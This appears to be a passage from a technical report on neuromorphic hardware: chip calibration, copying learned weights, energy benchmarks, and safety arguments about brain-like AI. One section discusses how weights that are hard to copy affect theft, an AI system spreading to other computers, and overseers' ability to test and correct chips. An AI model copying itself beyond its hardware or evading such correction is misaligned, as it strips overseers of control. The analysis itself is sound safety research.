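*Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2019) describes how a computer calibrates the circuits that send pulses along BrainScaleS-2's synapse rows. The computer sends a regular train of spikes through a circuit, records the response, and compares its strength with a target. It then changes a four-bit correction setting and measures again, halving the range of possible settings each time.

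Suppose a circuit is 12.5% too strong, and a control with settings from 0 to 15 weakens it by a further 2% at each step (illustrative numbers). The computer tries setting 8, which makes the circuit too weak, and then 4, which leaves it too strong. Setting 6 leaves it 0.5% too strong, and setting 7 makes it 1.5% too weak, so the computer keeps 6. Four measurements reduce the error from 12.5% to 0.5%. The remaining error is smaller than one step, so this control can't remove it.

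Grübl and colleagues ran the search on 128 simulated circuits before the chip went into production. The search later gave very similar results on 128 real circuits.

Calibrating other properties requires fitting a curve. On the older BrainScaleS wafer, a computer measures each neuron's synaptic time constant at a range of control values, then fits a curve that gives the control value for any desired time constant. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports that this significantly reduces the differences between neurons but does not eliminate them. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) adds that only part of the control range gives reasonable membrane time constants, which limits how precisely they can be set.

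A calibration is valid only for the chip it came from. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) therefore describes calibrating each BrainScaleS-2 chip separately and storing the results in a data bank. To run the same network on another chip, a user keeps the same target values and looks up the settings that produce them on that chip. The paper focuses mainly on how well neurons matched around half their maximum firing rate, so the calibrated chips may differ more when unusual inputs push their neurons outside the expected range.

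After calibration, all 128 neurons that Billaudelle and Weis's group tested could reproduce a set of complex firing patterns, with slight deviations in the number and timing of spikes. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that calibration reduced variation in the length of the synapses' input pulses to 0.3 nanoseconds, compared with a pulse length of about 4 nanoseconds for an ordinary spike.

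Kaiser and colleagues tried to infer a neuron's settings directly from its behaviour. They recorded one neuron under 600,000 combinations of seven settings, which produced about 16 minutes of recorded activity. They then trained a neural network to infer from a recording the settings that probably produced it. When they loaded the inferred settings, the neuron usually fired in a similar pattern and about as often as in the original recording. But its first spike tended to come too early, and its exact voltage curve could differ.

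This is difficult partly because quite different settings can produce nearly the same behaviour. The strength of one adaptation current remained very uncertain even when the other estimates were good. The method might eventually help match a neuron on one chip to a neuron on another, but this study used only one neuron.

### Connections that don't fit

Apart from analog variation, a network can also change because the software that loads it onto a chip drops some of its connections. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* examines this loss in random networks on the older wafer. When each neuron connected to 1% of the others, the software began to drop connections at about 6,000 neurons and dropped more than 10% of them at 10,000. When each neuron connected to 5% of the others, it dropped more than a quarter of them at 10,000 neurons.

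The wafer had enough synapses in total but only one in eight of the possible switches between its long-distance wires and its synapse rows, so the mapping software could not always find a free route. These results come from an early version of the software, and a newer version may do better.

This kind of loss is easier to oversee than mismatch, because the software can list exactly which connections are missing. A second wafer with the same configuration should lose the same connections, unless it has different defects.

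### Copying learned weights

In the iris-sorting experiment, Billaudelle and colleagues copied the wiring and weights of three trained neurons to four other groups of neurons. The accuracy of the copies differed from the original's by only 1.2%. They concluded that a calibrated system can use weights that another system has learned.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test, because all five groups were on one chip. They shared a temperature and a power supply, and the test would not have revealed a manufacturing difference that shifted every circuit on the chip in the same direction. The task also depended mostly on which connections existed, so small errors in their strength had little effect.

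The Pong experiment used three separate chips. The experimenters moved the settings for the neurons and the learning rule between chips, but each chip learned its own weights. This shows that a learning procedure can work on several chips, which is a weaker result than showing that learned weights can be copied between them.

The learned weights in that experiment also reflected differences between individual neurons. Some neurons responded to weak connections and others only to strong ones. Learning pushed the weights for unrewarded moves to just below each neuron's firing threshold, and the correlation between these weights and the thresholds was 0.76. Suppose a sensitive neuron starts firing at a weight of 15 and a less sensitive one at 25. Learning might leave unwanted connections at 14 and 24, and both neurons would stay silent. If someone copied the weight of 24 to a chip where the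 corresponding neuron starts firing at 15, that neuron would fire when it should stay silent.

Mismatch also affects the learning circuits. Some of BrainScaleS-2's spike-timing sensors consistently give higher readings than others. In the iris experiment, Billaudelle and colleagues had to cap the readings because an oversensitive sensor could strengthen its connection until it overpowered the teaching signal. Two chips with the same learning rule and training data will therefore usually learn somewhat different weights.

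A network can lose much more accuracy when its weights are copied from software than when they are copied from similar hardware. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* reports that one network scored 97% in software, 72% on the older BrainScaleS wafer, and 95% after further training with the wafer in the loop. Part of the initial drop came from storing each weight in only four bits, rather than from mismatch.

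The best evidence for analog memory comes from Wu and colleagues. Their memristor arrays did the multiplication during training, while a digital unit kept a precise copy of every weight and added up the small changes. The unit rewrote a memristor only when the total change exceeded a set threshold. The network scored 97.73% on handwritten digits. When weights trained this way were copied to other memristor chips, the loss in accuracy ranged from negligible to just under 2%. Weights trained in software lost much more. The larger networks in the study were simulated.

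Whether trained weights work on another chip probably depends on the kind of error present during training. Write errors on a memristor vary from one write to the next, so training has to find weights that tolerate them, and such weights should also work on other chips. If a flaw is fixed, the weights adjust to it during training. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* describes this as a key advantage of training on the physical array. It also makes the weights harder to copy, because the adjustments suit only that array.

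Designers can train one set of weights to work on many chips or fit the weights to a particular chip. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) describes the first approach, which simulates device errors during training. In a test that involved separating two crescent-shaped groups of points, at least 95% of the simulated arrays gave the right answer for 79.5% of the points, compared with 18.5% of the points after ordinary training. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) instead includes each amplifier's gain and offset in the training. This can recover accuracy on a particular chip, but it requires separate weights for every chip.

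Self-assembled networks have no equivalent of either method. A second nanowire network has different wires and junctions, so there is nowhere to write the first network's conductances. In reservoir computing, an operator could copy the digital weights of the output layer, but those weights work only with the voltages of the network they were trained on.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm. Like the two-pass rule in the bear experiment, this algorithm compares real data with false data, and it doesn't need an exact model of the hardware. If the algorithm exploits the quirks of one device, the weights it learns will be useful only on that device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the remark in Hinton's paper that the computation "dies with the hardware".

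In December 2022, Hinton told the investment firm Radical Ventures that mortal computation might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. Ordinary computers use precise manufacturing and a lot of energy to ensure that the same program runs identically on every machine. A learning machine could give up that guarantee and use whatever its circuits happen to do. But nobody could then load one program onto a billion machines. Hinton compared the machines to a billion toddlers, who each have to learn from examples.

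Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gave more emphasis to the disadvantages. A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by training a younger machine to imitate its outputs. Identical digital copies can train on different data and then average their weight changes. If one copy raises a weight by 0.2 and another raises it by 0.1, both can adopt an increase of 0.15. This works because the weight has the same effect in both copies. Hinton concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

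The transfer results don't fit the strict version of this idea. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a computation as mortal whenever it is not immortal, so a computation cannot be partly mortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) similarly describes the software as inseparable from the hardware. But copies on BrainScaleS-2 and on memristor chips kept nearly all their accuracy. Even Thompson's evolved circuit lost only about 7% of its score in another corner of its chip.

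However, these results don't refute Hinton's larger argument. The chips on which copying worked well have digital weight records, calibration circuits and careful write procedures, and their designers accepted the extra energy and space these require. Nobody has tested copying on a large machine that omits those safeguards to save power. Copying probably becomes harder as learning relies more on the quirks of individual devices.

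An engineer can also load an imperfect copy and train it briefly on the new hardware, as happened on the BrainScaleS wafer. This should be much faster than teaching the new chip from scratch, provided it has matching places for the old weights.

### What hard copying means for control

A system that is hard to copy is also harder to steal. Someone who breaks into a company's network can take a file of digital weights without touching the hardware. To take what a strongly mortal chip has learned, a thief would have to remove the chip or train another one to imitate it. The difficulty of copying would also keep an AI system on such a chip from spreading to other computers, and a company from running thousands of copies that share what they learn.

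Existing hybrid chips offer little of this protection. BrainScaleS-2 holds its weights in digital memory, and Wu's training system keeps a digital copy of every weight beside the memristors. Copying methods may also improve, which could weaken a safety plan that relies on their failure. And a thief may accept a copy that works slightly worse than the original.

Because chips differ, testing one gives overseers weaker evidence about the next. A small difference in accuracy can hide larger differences in behaviour. If two chips each score 92%, they may make their mistakes on different inputs and disagree in up to 16% of cases. Experiments that report only a copy's accuracy can't rule this out. Taught copies raise the same concern, since the newer chip was trained to imitate the older one only on the examples it received. A manufacturer might therefore have to test many units, or every unit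 if the use is critical.

Strongly mortal chips are also harder to back up and correct. A snapshot might still be useful on the original chip, but if that chip fails, its owner can't restore its knowledge on a replacement. If overseers discover a dangerous behaviour in a digital system, the manufacturer can correct the weights once and send the same update to every unit. With strongly mortal chips, it would have to retrain each unit separately and check that the correction had worked.

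Designers of hybrid chips, unlike those of self-assembled networks, can choose how much of this difficulty to accept. A precise digital record of the weights lets an owner back up a chip, repair it and load its knowledge onto others, but anyone who steals the record can do much the same. Encrypting the record and restricting access would reduce the risk of theft while keeping the backup.

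## What the hardware can do today, and whether advanced AI might run on it

The difficulty of copying or correcting a chip would matter far more if the chip could run an advanced AI system. By the end of 2026, no neuromorphic chip had come close to running one. Chips that learn by themselves have learned only small tasks, and the largest networks on brain-inspired hardware run on a digital chip that can't learn.

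### The main systems

The energy figures in this table come from different tasks and cover different amounts of equipment, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | Kind | Neurons or weights | Learns on the chip? | Best demonstrated task | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | Hybrid, with digital weights | 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses per chip | Yes | Handwritten digits, 98.0%, trained with a computer in the loop | 0.19 millijoules per heart recording for the chip, 1.56 for the whole system |
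| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital, spiking | Up to about 980,000 neurons per chip | Yes, but not in this task | A language model with 370 million weights, partly estimated | About 405 millijoules per generated token (estimate) |
| Intel Hala Point | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | Up to 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses | Yes | Conventional deep networks | Up to 2,600 watts |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, with neurons in software | About 150,000 neurons per chip | Yes | Spoken commands, 91.1%, learned on a prototype | About a twelfth of an Nvidia V100's for the same training (estimate) |
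| IBM NorthPole | Digital, without spikes | 224 megabytes of memory per chip | No | Language models with up to 8 billion weights | About 24 millijoules per token for a 3-billion-weight model |
| Phase-change memristor chip (*Science*, July 2026) | Analog memory | Weight grids of up to 128 × 128 | No | Reconstructing the brain's surface from scans | 12 to 25 times less power than similar special-purpose chips |

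A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.

NorthPole runs the largest networks partly because it leaves out most of what makes a chip neuromorphic. It keeps digital weights next to the circuits that use them, but it has no spikes or plasticity. In 2024, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues at IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on sixteen NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts. IBM has since built a rack of 288 cards for a model with 8 billion weights, which, like the smaller model, was trained on other computers.

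SpiNNaker2, the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker, is a grid of small general-purpose processors, so users can program any learning rule that fits in its memory. For example, in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* (2022), Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues used a prototype to train a network of about 25,000 weights from scratch to recognise spoken commands.

Hala Point can hold a billion neurons, but that number doesn't measure what the machine can do. A group at Sandia National Laboratories produced a more informative result in 2025, when it loaded the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain onto twelve Loihi 2 chips. The network had about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware. Spiking chips are well suited to irregular networks like this one, in which most neurons are silent at any moment. But the simulation used simplified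 neurons and did not reproduce the fly's behaviour.

Commercial analog memory is also growing. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that TetraMem finished designing its MLX300 chip in October and sent it for manufacture. The chip should hold up to 64 million four-bit weights in resistive memory. Its efficiency of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule is so far only a target. Self-assembled materials are much further behind. The nanowire network that classified handwritten digits did about as well as a simple classifier without the network.

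### A language model on Loihi 2

The Loihi 2 result is the closest that a spiking chip has come to mainstream AI. A standard language model, or transformer, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, used a different design that keeps a summary of fixed size. Each number *h* in the summary changes with every token according to

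*h*_new = *f* *h*_old + (1 − *f*) *c*

where *c* is a candidate value computed from the new token and *f*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep. If *h* is 0.5, *c* is 1 and *f* is 0.8, the new value is 0.6. This suits Loihi 2, whose neurons store their own state between steps. Within each layer, the weights also take only three values, −*c*, 0 and +*c* (here *c* is a fixed constant), so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions.

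The group built one of the model's repeating blocks on a single chip and made preliminary measurements on a 32-chip system. The speed and energy figures for the full model are estimates from this work. The comparison machines were a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, and an H100, a data-centre processor. These are the best results for each model across several text lengths:

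| Hardware and model | Tokens generated per second | Millijoules per generated token | Millijoules per token when reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, Qwen transformer, 500 million weights | 15.4 | 785 | 4.4 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 13.5 | 9,800 | 0.9 |
| H100, transformer, 370 million weights | 22.9 | 5,500 | 3.8 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as the Jetson and 24 times less than the H100 running the same model. When reading a long prompt, it used four times more than the H100. The H100 does thousands of calculations at once, so generating one token at a time for a single user leaves most of it idle. A long prompt gives it many tokens to process together. Data centres also keep it busy by serving many users at the same time, so the 24-fold advantage wouldn't hold there.

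The models also differed in quality. On six standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the Qwen model averaged 51.1%, while the adapted version of the Loihi model averaged 39.8% when simulated on a graphics processor. Guessing would score about 33%. So the Jetson used twice as much energy per token, but ran a considerably better model. It also used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, and using fewer bits would probably have reduced the Jetson's energy use.

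Abreu and colleagues emphasise that Loihi 2's energy per token stays constant as the text gets longer, while the Jetson's rises to about 1,200 millijoules at 16,000 tokens. Much of this advantage comes from the algorithm, since the same model's energy per generated token also stayed almost constant on the H100.

The 32-chip system held roughly 12 million weights per chip. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 86,000 chips, the equivalent of 75 Hala Points. At Intel's maximum synapse count, it would need eight Hala Points. A well-optimised model would probably need somewhere between eight and 75, but even eight would be a very large installation by the standards of neuromorphic research.

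### The memristor chip and the factor of 478

*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) reports on an analog memory chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The chip solves equations that describe how a shape changes over time, and a small neural network supplies the rate of change. Its test task was to fit a smooth surface to the folds of a brain in a medical scan.

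A computer solves such equations in small steps. Long steps save time but cause errors, so the program keeps estimating the error and adjusting the step size. In *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026) set a phase-change device to a chosen conductance and let it drift by a predictable amount. The changing conductance represents the step size, which avoids most of the digital search for a suitable step.

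The published speed-up over an Nvidia A100 ranges from 50 to 478 times, and the headline figure of 478 comes from the least exact version of the task. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) reports that at the strictest error tolerance, one part in ten million, the A100 took about 21 seconds and the new system 426 milliseconds, a ratio of roughly 50. At the loosest tolerance, one part in ten, the times were 1.8 seconds and 3.8 milliseconds, a ratio of about 470.

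The comparison also favours the chip in two other ways. The A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia has released much faster processors since. The times for the full task also combine measurements on the chip with simulations of the rest of the system. Against other special-purpose chips for such equations, the speed-up was 3.8 to 36 times, which is still a strong result. Maier adds that the gain applies to this particular procedure, and warns that a figure of "up to 5,089×" from an editorial summary doesn't appear in the abstract.

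Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes a chip that completes one round of its calculation in 2.12 milliseconds. The title's comparison with the brain refers to this kind of delay and is easy to misread. The largest weight grid in the chip's neural network has 16,384 entries, each set to one of sixteen levels. Engineers load the weights beforehand, so the chip doesn't learn the task itself.

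### What an energy figure leaves out

Neuromorphic hardware can save energy because it moves less data and because its processors can sleep until a spike arrives. Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester gives both reasons in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026). Both savings depend on the task. Processors have little time to sleep when a network's neurons fire constantly, and a network too large for one chip has to send data between chips.

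Tests on small tasks tend to exaggerate the advantages of neuromorphic chips. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from electrical recordings of the brain in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks. That saving could be valuable in a battery-powered headset. But a small network can fit entirely in a chip's own memory, while a conventional processor running it may spend most of its energy on overheads that would hardly matter for a larger network, so the factor of 40 can't be carried over to a language model.

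Some energy comparisons cover only part of a system. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) reports energy use "thousands of times less" than current approaches for a design in which analog oscillators replace the first layer of an image-recognition network. If that layer used, for illustration, a tenth of the original network's energy, the network would still need nine-tenths as much energy as before, even if the oscillators used none.

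Energy figures that leave out the converters, memory or host computer can mislead in the same way, since together these parts can use more energy than the analog circuits. A figure in operations per joule for the analog array leaves out most of this energy.

Published energy figures also often leave out idle power. Suppose a device draws 90 milliwatts while idle and 100 milliwatts while working, and takes 10 milliseconds per answer. Each answer takes 0.1 millijoules of extra energy (10 milliwatts × 10 milliseconds), but the device uses 1 millijoule in total during that time. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either number, although the second is ten times the first.

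### NeuroBench

About a hundred researchers from universities and companies, including Intel and several neuromorphic start-ups, designed a common set of tests to make such comparisons fairer. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) argues that the lack of accepted benchmarks makes it hard to measure the field's progress or identify which approaches work. Few groups had adopted earlier benchmarks.

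NeuroBench tests algorithms separately from hardware because many researchers still develop spiking networks on ordinary computers. Its algorithm track has four tasks: learning new categories from a few examples, detecting objects with an event camera (which reports changes in brightness instead of full pictures), predicting a monkey's movements from its brain activity, and forecasting a chaotic signal. It measures accuracy, memory use and the number of operations a network needs, excluding multiplications by zero.

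The monkey task shows why researchers find spiking networks attractive. A conventional network and a spiking network each explained 59.3% of the variation in one monkey's movements. For each prediction, the conventional network needed 3,836 multiply-and-add operations, while the spiking network needed only 276 additions, because about 99.7% of its neurons were silent at any moment and a spike doesn't require a multiplication.

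The saving was less certain when the group tried to improve accuracy. They gave the spiking network a longer stretch of past data for each prediction and rescaled its inputs. The network became much more accurate, but the number of operations rose about a hundredfold.

Silent neurons don't always save work either. A conventional network for the event-camera task needed 87% of the full number of operations, even though 63% of its neurons' outputs were zero. It needed more than the remaining 37% mainly because an intermediate step rescaled the outputs and turned many of the zeros into other numbers. Papers that report only how rarely neurons are active can therefore overstate the benefit.

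Operation counts still don't measure energy use. The first version of this track also assumes a digital machine that works in steps, an assumption that suits analog chips poorly. The system track measures finished hardware. One of its first two tasks is to tell from one-second recordings whether a microphone is in an airport, a park, a bus or street traffic. The other, an optimisation problem, is to find the largest group of points in a network that have no direct links between them.

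Participants may use any algorithm for these tasks, so they must report accuracy along with speed and energy. Their measurements must also include preparing inputs and processing outputs, which often happen on a separate conventional chip. For the audio task, they report both idle and active power, which would show the tenfold gap in the example above.

Because the chips differ so much, Yik and colleagues let participants choose how to measure power and ask them to document the method, which is a weakness in the rules. Makers of neuromorphic hardware also helped choose the tasks, which favour uses their chips already serve. That is reasonable for buyers of hearing aids or sensors, but a top score would be very little evidence of whether a chip could run an advanced AI system.

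### Un-0, an image generator on simulated oscillators

The most ambitious recent claim is about a chip that does not exist yet. In June 2026, Unconventional AI, a start-up led by former Databricks head of AI Naveen Rao, released an image generator called Un-0. Its *Introducing Un-0* (2026) presents the generator as a first step towards computers that run AI on about a thousandth of today's energy.

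Un-0 computes with oscillators, simple units that repeat a cycle as a metronome does. Each oscillator *i* has a phase *θ*ᵢ, its position in the cycle, which changes according to the Kuramoto model:

d*θ*ᵢ/d*t* = *ω*ᵢ + *K*ᵢ₁ sin(*θ*₁ − *θ*ᵢ) + … + *K*ᵢₙ sin(*θ*ₙ − *θ*ᵢ)

Here *ω*ᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and *K*ᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator *j* pulls on it. Take two oscillators that pull on each other with equal strength *K*. The difference between their phases, *φ*, follows

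d*φ*/d*t* = (*ω*₂ − *ω*₁) − 2*K* sin *φ*

If two oscillators have equal natural speeds and are coupled to each other with a positive strength *K*, the phase difference *φ* between them shrinks to zero and they move in step. If *K* is negative, they settle half a cycle apart. If the second is naturally faster by 1 unit and *K* is 1, they settle where sin *φ* = 0.5, with the second 30 degrees ahead. The coupling strengths therefore determine the pattern the oscillators settle into, much as weights determine the output of a neural network.

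To make an image, Un-0 starts thousands of oscillators at random phases. A smaller group, set to a pattern that stands for a category such as "volcano", shifts the phases of the rest. After a fixed time, the program reads all the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Training adjusts the oscillators' natural speeds and the couplings between them in advance.

All of this happens in software on ordinary processors. Unconventional AI writes that Un-0 "validates" that AI can run more efficiently on physical hardware, but a simulation can't validate that because it doesn't measure the hardware's energy use. The simulation does show that a network of oscillators can generate recognisable images, which is a necessary first result.

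The couplings could be the hard part of building the chip. The largest version has 16,384 oscillators, and if each one can influence every other with a separately set strength, it needs about 268 million couplings, roughly 2,000 times as many as BrainScaleS-2 has synapses. An oscillator is a simple circuit, but storing and applying that many couplings will take space and energy, and designers may have to leave many of them out.

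The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* goes further than the company on image quality, calling the results comparable to "state-of-the-art diffusion models like Stable Diffusion". Unconventional AI's model page, *Un-0*, offers two kinds of model, for images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. The original Stable Diffusion, from 2022, made images of 512 × 512 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's largest. It also followed written descriptions, while Un-0 only accepts a category from a fixed list.

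The Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. Un-0's best score at 64 × 64 is 6.74. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, this is comparable to early generators such as Google's BigGAN, from 2018. The article also quotes the company's admission that conventional generators are "still stronger on absolute quality and parameter efficiency". The released results therefore don't support the comparison with Stable Diffusion.

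Larger versions do score better. Increasing the number of oscillators from 6,656 to 16,384 improved the score by 20%, from 8.41 to 6.74 (lower is better), but the number of possible couplings grew sixfold.

Investors put $475 million into the company's seed round in December 2025, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Krishnamoorthy, who works at the company, gives its target as "1000x efficiency in 5 years" on a slide in *The next substrate for intelligence*. The investment is good evidence that the company can afford to build a chip, but nobody can test the thousandfold saving until the chip exists. The company plans to make chips that run trained models, so even if it succeeds, they might not learn in use.

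### The distance to frontier AI

The strongest AI models on conventional digital hardware now work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The systems in this section recognise digits and spoken words, fit a surface to a scan, make thumbnail images and run small language models. The most capable of them is an ordinary language model with 8 billion weights, running on NorthPole, an unusual digital chip.

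Neuromorphic chips also fall short in training. Frontier models depend on training with enormous numbers of examples, which conventional processors do using backpropagation. The local learning rules that neuromorphic chips can run themselves have worked on networks many orders of magnitude smaller. A neuromorphic chip could still run a frontier model trained on other machines, if it were built with enough memory. This looks like the most plausible way for advanced AI to reach brain-inspired hardware. Using a chip like NorthPole would change the model's cost and speed more than how it works, since the weights would stay digital and fixed.

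A breakthrough in on-chip learning could narrow the gap faster than progress over the past decade suggests, especially if AI systems help design the chips and learning rules. But a new chip has to compete with conventional processors, which keep improving and already have a huge amount of software written for them.

### The argument about nanowires

Rager and Webster expected neuromorphic hardware to play a significant role in AI, mainly because it uses little energy and might be cheap to make. They thought nanowire networks might one day become standard devices for running trained models. In their scenario, a digital computer would first use the physics-aware method described earlier to train the network by adjusting extra input signals, and the network would then work without the computer.

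They were less worried that such a network would become an advanced AI that improves itself. Most of the memory in today's nanowire networks fades quickly, so a network is less likely to be able to build on its own changes over a long period. They said their concern would increase with lasting memory, reliable control of the network's plasticity, or cheap kits that let hobbyists make the devices.

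The point about memory holds for a nanowire network that has to learn everything inside itself, but it is a weaker reason for reassurance in general. A frontier language model's weights are usually fixed during use, yet it can carry out long projects by keeping notes in files. A nanowire network could likewise be one component of a system with a digital memory. The stronger reason to doubt this route is that nobody knows how to train a large nanowire network to do anything complicated, and progress since 2023 has started from a very low base.

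The researchers' case for the hardware's promise rests on a rough comparison. They had energy figures for nanowires only from single 10-millisecond pulses, not from continuous work. To compare spiking hardware with graphics processors, they assumed that one synaptic operation is equivalent to ten ordinary arithmetic operations, a ratio taken from a single test on handwritten digits. They acknowledged both limits. The figures justify research into the devices but not a forecast about advanced AI.

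Even so, Rager and Webster wanted safety work to begin early. They noted that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing had only one paragraph on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They proposed funding people who already build the hardware to study its safety, since few others understand the physics. The proposal makes sense even if nanowires never run anything advanced, because methods for understanding analog networks could also help with memristor chips.

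### Brain-like algorithms on ordinary chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that an AI could work like a brain without running on brain-like hardware. Such an AI would learn and choose by the same broad principles as a human brain, and Byrnes expects that researchers could write those principles as ordinary software. In a later essay on computing requirements, Byrnes estimated that one high-end consumer graphics card would probably be enough to run such software at human level.

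The disagreement is about which features of the brain give it its abilities. If they come from its learning algorithm and overall organisation, spikes and analog voltages are details of how biology implements these, and a digital computer can use something more convenient instead. If they depend on fine physical detail, a digital simulation might be too slow or use too much power, and special hardware would be important. The evidence so far favours the first view, at least for useful AI. Today's frontier models don't use spikes, and most of the local learning rules in this report worked in simulation before anyone tried them on a chip. Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed is much less certain, because nobody has the algorithm.

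Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised a different worry, about "neuromorphic AI", by which Bostrom meant AI that borrows from the brain's design, whatever chip it runs on. Bostrom was considering whether to encourage whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain. Research towards it might reveal enough about how the brain works for someone to build a powerful AI based on it before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Such an AI might lack the human motives that an emulation would inherit, and its builders might not understand it well enough to give it safe goals.

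This argument is strong when people copy a mechanism without knowing why it works. It applies less to existing neuromorphic chips, which borrow simple mechanisms such as thresholds and timing rules but leave out the systems that give an animal its motives. The forecast behind the argument has also weakened, because digital models quickly reached their present abilities through large-scale training, before neuroscience came close to explaining the brain in the detail Bostrom's scenario requires. Rhodes acknowledges in Scallan's interview that the brain is still hard to use as a blueprint because so much about it is unknown.

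Other researchers hope that learning more about the brain will make AI safer. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives three reasons. People cope well with unfamiliar situations, whereas a small, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make an AI mistake a chihuahua for a microwave. People also usually understand what an incomplete instruction means. And neuroscientists have spent decades working out what complex networks of neurons do, so their methods may help others inspect artificial networks.

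The essay accepts that human minds are not always safe, and that scientists can't yet explain many of the abilities they want to copy. Bostrom's worry and this hope are compatible, because both depend on how well people understand what they copy. A mechanism for interpreting instructions might make an AI safer if researchers knew how it worked and where it failed, while a powerful learning mechanism copied without that knowledge might make it less safe. Neither outcome requires a neuromorphic chip. Spiking neurons don't give a chip human caution or common sense, and researchers could probably apply any safety lesson from neuroscience to conventional digital models sooner.

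## Predicting what a learned chip will do

Even a chip limited to small tasks might steer a robot or monitor a patient's heartbeat, so its owner will want to know how it will behave on new inputs. The owner can simulate the chip, prove properties of its network, or test it many times. These methods have serious limits even on ordinary neural networks. On analog circuits, each method also has to allow for the errors the circuits introduce, and a chip that learns in use may change after the prediction is made.

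### Software twins

A software twin is a simulation of one particular chip, based on measurements of that chip and its design. With an accurate twin, an operator could test dangerous inputs safely, or run the simulation ahead of the chip to predict what the chip would learn. The twin needs the circuit equations, the value of every parameter in them, the chip's current state and the inputs the chip will receive.

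Chip designers routinely simulate the range of circuits a factory is likely to produce, but these simulations don't describe any particular chip. Grübl and colleagues rehearsed their calibration on such "virtual instances", each with its own fixed set of random manufacturing errors. They also warn that simulating a complete circuit is much harder than simulating its components, because errors pass from one part to the next and the settings depend on one another.

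Fitting a twin to a real chip is difficult even for one neuron. Kaiser and colleagues inferred a neuron's settings from its behaviour, then drew 1,000 plausible combinations of settings and ran each on the chip. The results varied considerably more than repeated runs with the true settings did. A twin based on such estimates would have this uncertainty as well as the chip's ordinary noise.

A digital twin of BrainScaleS-2 can at least have the chip's exact weights and wiring, but a twin of a memristor array depends on measured conductances, which may drift. For a nanowire network, an engineer could fit a general-purpose model to the signals at its electrodes, but would have little reason to trust the model on inputs very different from those used to fit it. A twin may also leave out physical effects that matter, such as the stray couplings in Thompson's evolved circuit.

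### How a small error grows

Suppose the twin's voltages start slightly wrong, by an amount *d*₀. In many systems the error then changes roughly exponentially for a while:

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(*λt*)

The number *λ*, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, depends on the network. If *λ* is positive, the network is chaotic, and small errors grow. An error of 0.1% reaches 10% when e^(*λt*) = 100, so

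*t* = ln(100) / *λ* ≈ 4.6/*λ*.

If *λ* is 0.1 per microsecond, that takes 46 microseconds. Measuring the chip ten times more accurately would reduce the initial error to 0.01% but extend the useful forecast only to 6.9/*λ*, or 69 microseconds. Doubling the original 46 microseconds would take a hundredfold improvement in accuracy.

A wrong parameter has a similar effect even if the twin starts in the right state. It soon causes a small error in the voltages, which then grows at the same rate. The error stops growing once it is as large as the signal's normal range. By then the twin can't predict when a neuron will fire, though it may still predict how often, much as a climate model can estimate average rainfall without forecasting the weather on a given day.

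If *λ* is negative, initial errors shrink. Below its threshold, a leaky membrane with a steady input has *λ* = −1/τ, where τ is its time constant. If τ is 10 microseconds, an initial error of 1 millivolt falls to 0.01 millivolts after 46 microseconds. A parameter error doesn't disappear, but its effect stays limited. If the twin's input current is 1% too strong, its voltage will settle 1% too far above rest.

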